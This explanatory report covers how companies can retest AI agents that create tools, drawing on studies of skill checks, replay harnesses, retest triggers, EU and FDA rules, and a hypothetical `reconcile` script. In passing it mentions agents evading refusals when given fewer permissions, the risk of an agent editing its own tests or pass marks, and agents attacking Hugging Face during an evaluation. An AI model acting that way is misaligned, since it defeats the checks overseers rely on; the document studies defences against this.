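A tool that is safe for one job may be unsafe for a later one, so checking it only at creation isn't enough. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool before the harness stores it, then having a second model reassess it whenever the agent tries to use it in a new context. Mao and colleagues tested a similar two-stage check for skills with the OpenClaw assistant. The check removed or narrowed unsafe steps when the agent saved a skill, and ranked risky skills lower when the agent later searched for one. In new sessions after the learning phase, the agent retrieved unsafe skills for 8.7% of tasks with the check and 35.3% without it, and caused harm in 4.0% instead of 21.3%. Performance on harmless tasks changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points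 during learning, but the agent completed fewer of them in the new sessions. A second version of the check avoided most of that loss but reduced harm by less.

These results come from skills that contained harmful steps. The check might do less for a tool like `reconcile`, which has no harmful steps to remove but needs a record of the jobs it suits. *SkillHarness* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate computers. It gives every stored skill a boundary, which is a set of conditions under which the agent may safely use it. The agent learns these boundaries by trying tasks and analysing its successes and failures.

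A boundary for `reconcile` could limit it to supplier payments. This would be safer than a list of forbidden data, because the agent could recognize the June request as outside the boundary even if nobody had thought of salaries in March. The agent would then have to write a new script or ask someone where the results should go.

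## When a changed toolset calls for a new test

The reporting agent can write several scripts in a day, so the company cannot repeat its whole pre-release test after each one. It cannot rely on the old result forever either. It has four ways to keep a test result informative, and it can combine them:

| Strategy | What the company runs | What triggers it | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
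| Freeze the toolset | The original test, once | Nothing, until someone lifts the freeze | The agent cannot keep useful tools | Changes in the model, the data or the users |
| Retest after defined changes | The original test again | A change on a list, such as a new model or permission | Staff time and model calls for each full test | Changes that nobody listed or recorded |
| Replay earlier cases | Saved jobs that the agent once did well | Every new or edited tool | Collecting the cases and running them each time | Problems that no saved case contains |
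| Test with the greatest authority | A series of jobs in which the agent builds tools, with every permission it may later hold | Release, then any increase in that maximum | A realistic copy of the company's systems | Tools and data that appear only in deployment |

### A frozen toolset can still give different results

To freeze the reporting agent's tools, the company has to refuse new tool registrations, empty the agent's folder after each job, and pin the versions of the harness and its libraries. If scripts stay in the folder, the agent can run them with `run_python` without registering them as tools.

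Even so, the old result can go out of date. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an agent that interviews job candidates by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart, and scored each on nine aspects such as delays and interruptions. In that time the firm released changes to the agent's behaviour only three times.

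Corrected for differences between reviewers, the combined score rose by 0.53 standard deviations. The largest jump, 0.34, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release. The score rose by 0.20 around the April release and by 0.12 around the late-July release, and did not rise around the mid-July one. A firm that retested only after releases would not have detected the largest change until July.

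Zhang and Esposito could not determine what caused the jump. Someone may have changed a setting that the code repository doesn't record, or the model's supplier may have updated it without changing its name. The interviews may also have changed, since software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. So the agent might have changed less than its score did.

They also estimated how long a test result stays useful. Let $q$ be the variance that unexplained changes add to the score each week, $P$ the remaining uncertainty just after a test (also a variance), and $D$ the size of a change the firm cares about. The uncertainty grows to the size of $D$ after

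$$h = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

weeks. With $D$ set to 0.20, the size of the April change, $h$ comes to about five weeks. The plausible range runs from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches say little about $q$, and almost all of the unexplained movement came from the late-May jump. Zara's score also mostly improved, and the study did not involve created tools. Other companies shouldn't copy the five weeks, but the study is a good reason to put some time limit on a test result, even for an agent whose tools never change.

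A comparison between an old test and a new one also depends on who grades them. One of Zara's reviewers scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another. After the stricter reviewer joined, the uncorrected scores showed almost no improvement. The same could happen if a company upgrades the model that grades its tests. The company can avoid this by having the old and new graders score some of the same runs.

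### Choosing what triggers a full retest

A list of triggers works only if someone records the things on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, propose a written contract that states what an agent must do to be accepted, with a record of the exact setup that the evidence covers. The record includes the model, the harness, the tool versions, the data and the program that checks the answers. A test that nobody ran counts as "not run", never as a pass. The researchers have not yet tested whether the contract improves an agent's work.

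If `reconcile` gets a new version, the setup no longer matches the record. Running the full test after every mismatch would cause the same trouble as reauthorizing an agent whenever its configuration hash changes. The record is more useful for showing what changed, so the company can check whether the change is on its list.

The company also needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison by Liu and Han of seven models in three coding harnesses. On a set of hard tasks, a median of 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail when the researchers reran the same setup, and the figure was also 13% when they changed the harness. At that rate, about 13 results in a test of 100 such tasks would change on a rerun. If each is equally likely to go either way, the total would typically move by three or four tasks and occasionally by seven. A single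 retest that scores five tasks lower is therefore weak evidence that a new tool did harm, so a comparison with and without the tool needs several runs of each.

The list should include an expiry date as well as events. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume a fairly stable system. An agent weakens that assumption when it chooses tools as it works, accumulates memory or gains helper agents after certification. For what testers can't measure, their paper suggests setting conditions under which the evidence expires and naming someone responsible for acting on them. For the reporting agent, a manager could be required to arrange a new test or stop the agent after a fixed number of weeks.

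### Replaying earlier cases when the agent changes itself

A replay is cheaper than a full test because it uses a small set of saved jobs. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested this with agents that write instructions for themselves. When the agent's scores stall or fall, the harness tells it, and the agent writes a rule to fix the problem. The rule takes effect on trial, and the harness then decides whether to keep it:

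1. The harness replays up to three sessions in which the agent had the same problem, and up to two "protected" sessions in which it had done well on at least some measures.
2. It scores each replay from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools.
3. It keeps the rule only if the target measure rises by at least 0.05 in one of the problem sessions and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

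With $\Delta_j(s_i)$ as the change in measure $j$ when the harness replays session $s_i$, the second condition is

$$\Delta_j(s_i) > -0.05 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

The regression guard applies the same limit to the rules as a group. It replays every saved case with all the current rules in force and fails the rule set if any case has dropped by 0.05 or more on any measure. If task completion falls from 0.80 to 0.74 in one case, the rule set fails even if fifty other cases have improved.

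In 16 runs with four models, the harness kept 420 rules and rejected 383 based on replays. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had fixed the original problem but made something else worse. So a third of the rules that fixed their problem (211 of 631) caused damage that a test of the problem alone would have missed.

Some of that damage may be noise. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat the replays to see whether they gave the same verdict, and a drop of 0.05 can happen by chance. But with only two protected sessions, the harness must also have missed some real damage. Its overall effect on the agents' work is uncertain too. All 16 runs scored higher with the harness than without it, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The study also did not compare it with a harness that kept every rule.

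Liu and colleagues report results for a related system, GUARD, that does include such a comparison. It weighs the gains from a change to the harness against the losses. Accuracy on 236 tasks in five fields averaged 65.8% with the original harness, 66.5% with GUARD, and 56.1% when the researchers always adopted the best-looking change. The check barely raised the original score, but it prevented a loss of about ten points.

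Changes that are harmless individually can together make an agent worse. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the agent went from slightly better than the unmodified version to slightly worse. Every rule had passed its own check or trial. The decline was spread thinly over many tasks, so the regression guard could not have caught it, because it flags only drops of at least 0.05 in saved cases. A large collection of rules may also distract the agent in ways that a replay doesn't reproduce. Four other runs with comparable data showed no clear decline.

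The harness cost 72% more to run than the plain agent and took 1.7 to 7 times as long. Most of the delay came from scoring the agent after every turn. A company that only replays cases for new tools could skip that scoring. The harness couldn't replay cases on Terminal-Bench because each replay would have meant rebuilding the task's environment. It relied instead on a weaker check of later sessions, which rejected no rules. Tools that send payments or emails cause a similar problem, since the company can replay them only against a simulated service.

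The rules in this experiment were text, so the results don't show how often a created tool causes collateral damage. Code is easier to check in one respect, because the company can run `reconcile` on the last twelve bank statements without the model and compare the matches with those its accountants approved. The company also needs to replay some whole jobs, because the model may choose the tool when it shouldn't. Neither kind of replay would show that the agent had become less safe unless it measured safety. If every saved job concerns supplier payments, replaying them won't show how the agent handles salaries.

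### Testing with the greatest authority the agent will hold

Before release, the company can test the agent with every permission it might later receive, letting it build tools over a long series of jobs and keep its tool library from one job to the next. For the reporting agent, the test would include access to the exchange-rate host and any other service the company expects to connect within the year.

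If $A_{\max}$ is the set of effects those permissions allow, then any later tool $c$ that runs within them satisfies

$$e(c) \subseteq A_{\max}$$

The agent had the chance to cause all of those effects during the test. New scripts alone therefore don't call for another full test, no matter how many the agent writes, but a permission outside $A_{\max}$ does.

The formula covers which effects are possible but not how often the agent will cause them. A library built from a year of real invoices may give the agent habits that a two-week test never shows. The agent may also act differently with fewer permissions, for example by looking for a way round a refusal. The company should therefore run some of the jobs with the permissions the agent will have on its first day.

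This is also the most dangerous of the four tests to run carelessly. The company needs fake payroll data, dummy accounts and a simulated version of each outside service, because an agent with real credentials can do real damage during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI responded by training its frontier models without live internet access and no longer relying on sandboxing alone to contain them. An accounting agent needs much less containment, but it still shouldn't have a working bank password during the test.

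### What AI companies' own frameworks require

Leading AI companies have published rules for when they reassess their models. These rules mainly cover severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so they don't specify when an ordinary business should retest its agent. But they do show which triggers the companies find workable.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets thresholds for AI capabilities and commits the company to publishing risk reports on its models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the reports come every three to six months. Anthropic also provides for updates on individual models between reports.

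Fixed dates can leave too little time for good tests. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company once finished three days late because its teams wanted more time to bring out the model's full ability. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. At each stage it judges whether the protections suffice for the model's capabilities and access. New evidence can also prompt a reassessment. *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026, after further evaluations, OpenAI moved Astra into the highest risk category for cybersecurity.

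Creating a tool is not one of these triggers. A new tool could still matter indirectly if it helped a model reach one of the thresholds or needed access that the last review had not considered.

### Created tools under European rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help model developers comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer. Its safety chapter, which covers developers of the most capable models, calls for an updated risk report when a model's abilities or circumstances change materially, and lists access to additional tools as an example of such a change. A created tool could therefore count if its effect were large enough. But the commitment falls on the model's developer, who will normally never hear about `reconcile`.

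The AI Act itself has a rule for whole systems. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that has already passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market or into use that meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment.
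- It affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

The Act therefore neither names created tools nor exempts them. Matching payments to invoices is probably not a high-risk use, but screening job applicants is. Suppose a recruitment agent builds a tool that ranks applicants by a new method the provider never planned for. If the tool makes the system less accurate or harder for people to oversee, it could well be a substantial modification. A tool that only converts file formats would not be one.

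Article 43(4) also says that if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment and technical documents do not count as substantial modifications. It is debatable whether an agent "continues to learn" when it saves scripts but its model stays the same. But the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes, so a provider has good reason to describe in advance which tools its agent may make.

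These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical device regulation offers a precedent. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again each time. For devices that use AI, FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.

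A plan for the reporting agent could look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it could say for the reporting agent |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | Scripts that match supplier payments to invoices, read and write only in the project folder, and do not use the network |
| Testing protocol | Run the script on twelve saved statements, accept no new wrong matches, and replay ten whole jobs three times each |
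| Risks and safeguards | A script could overwrite a report or repeat an error every month, so the harness keeps backups and an accountant checks a sample |

Any tool that the first row doesn't cover, or that fails the tests in the second row, goes to a person. The March version of `reconcile` fits the plan, but the April version doesn't because it contacts the exchange-rate host.

The comparison with medical devices is imperfect because a manufacturer designs each change, tests it and answers to the regulator for the result, whereas here the agent writes the change. The harness therefore has to run the tests, and the agent must not be able to edit the saved statements, the pass marks or the record of results. Tayebati and colleagues impose the same restriction on their agents and assume the agents aren't trying to get round it. An agent's future tools are also harder to list than a device's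 planned updates, so this plan specifies the job and the permissions instead of the code.

### Which test each change to `reconcile` needs

Most created tools resemble the March script, which does an old job within old permissions. The other changes that the company might face in its first few months need more attention:

| Change | New authority? | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| March: the agent saves `reconcile` | No | The saved statements and a few whole jobs |
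| April: the script fetches exchange rates | Yes, for the tool | The March replay, plus jobs that tempt the agent to put private data in the request |
| June: someone uses the tool for salaries | No | New test jobs with salary data, before the agent does this work |
| No recorded change for several weeks | No | A sample of the original test, graded in the same way |

How much testing the April version needs depends on what the pre-release test covered. If the agent could already write scripts that contacted the exchange-rate host, and testers saw how it handled the ledger, the company can run just a few extra jobs. If the agent could reach the host only through `http_get`, the testers never saw it send data from inside a script, so the company should run the full set of jobs that involve private data before it grants the access.

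The June change is the easiest to miss. It alters neither the tool nor the agent's permissions, so it would not set off a trigger based on either. Freezing the toolset would not have prevented the problem if the company had tested `reconcile` on supplier payments and included it in the freeze. The company needs to list new kinds of data and work as separate triggers. A boundary that limits `reconcile` to supplier payments could also serve as this trigger.
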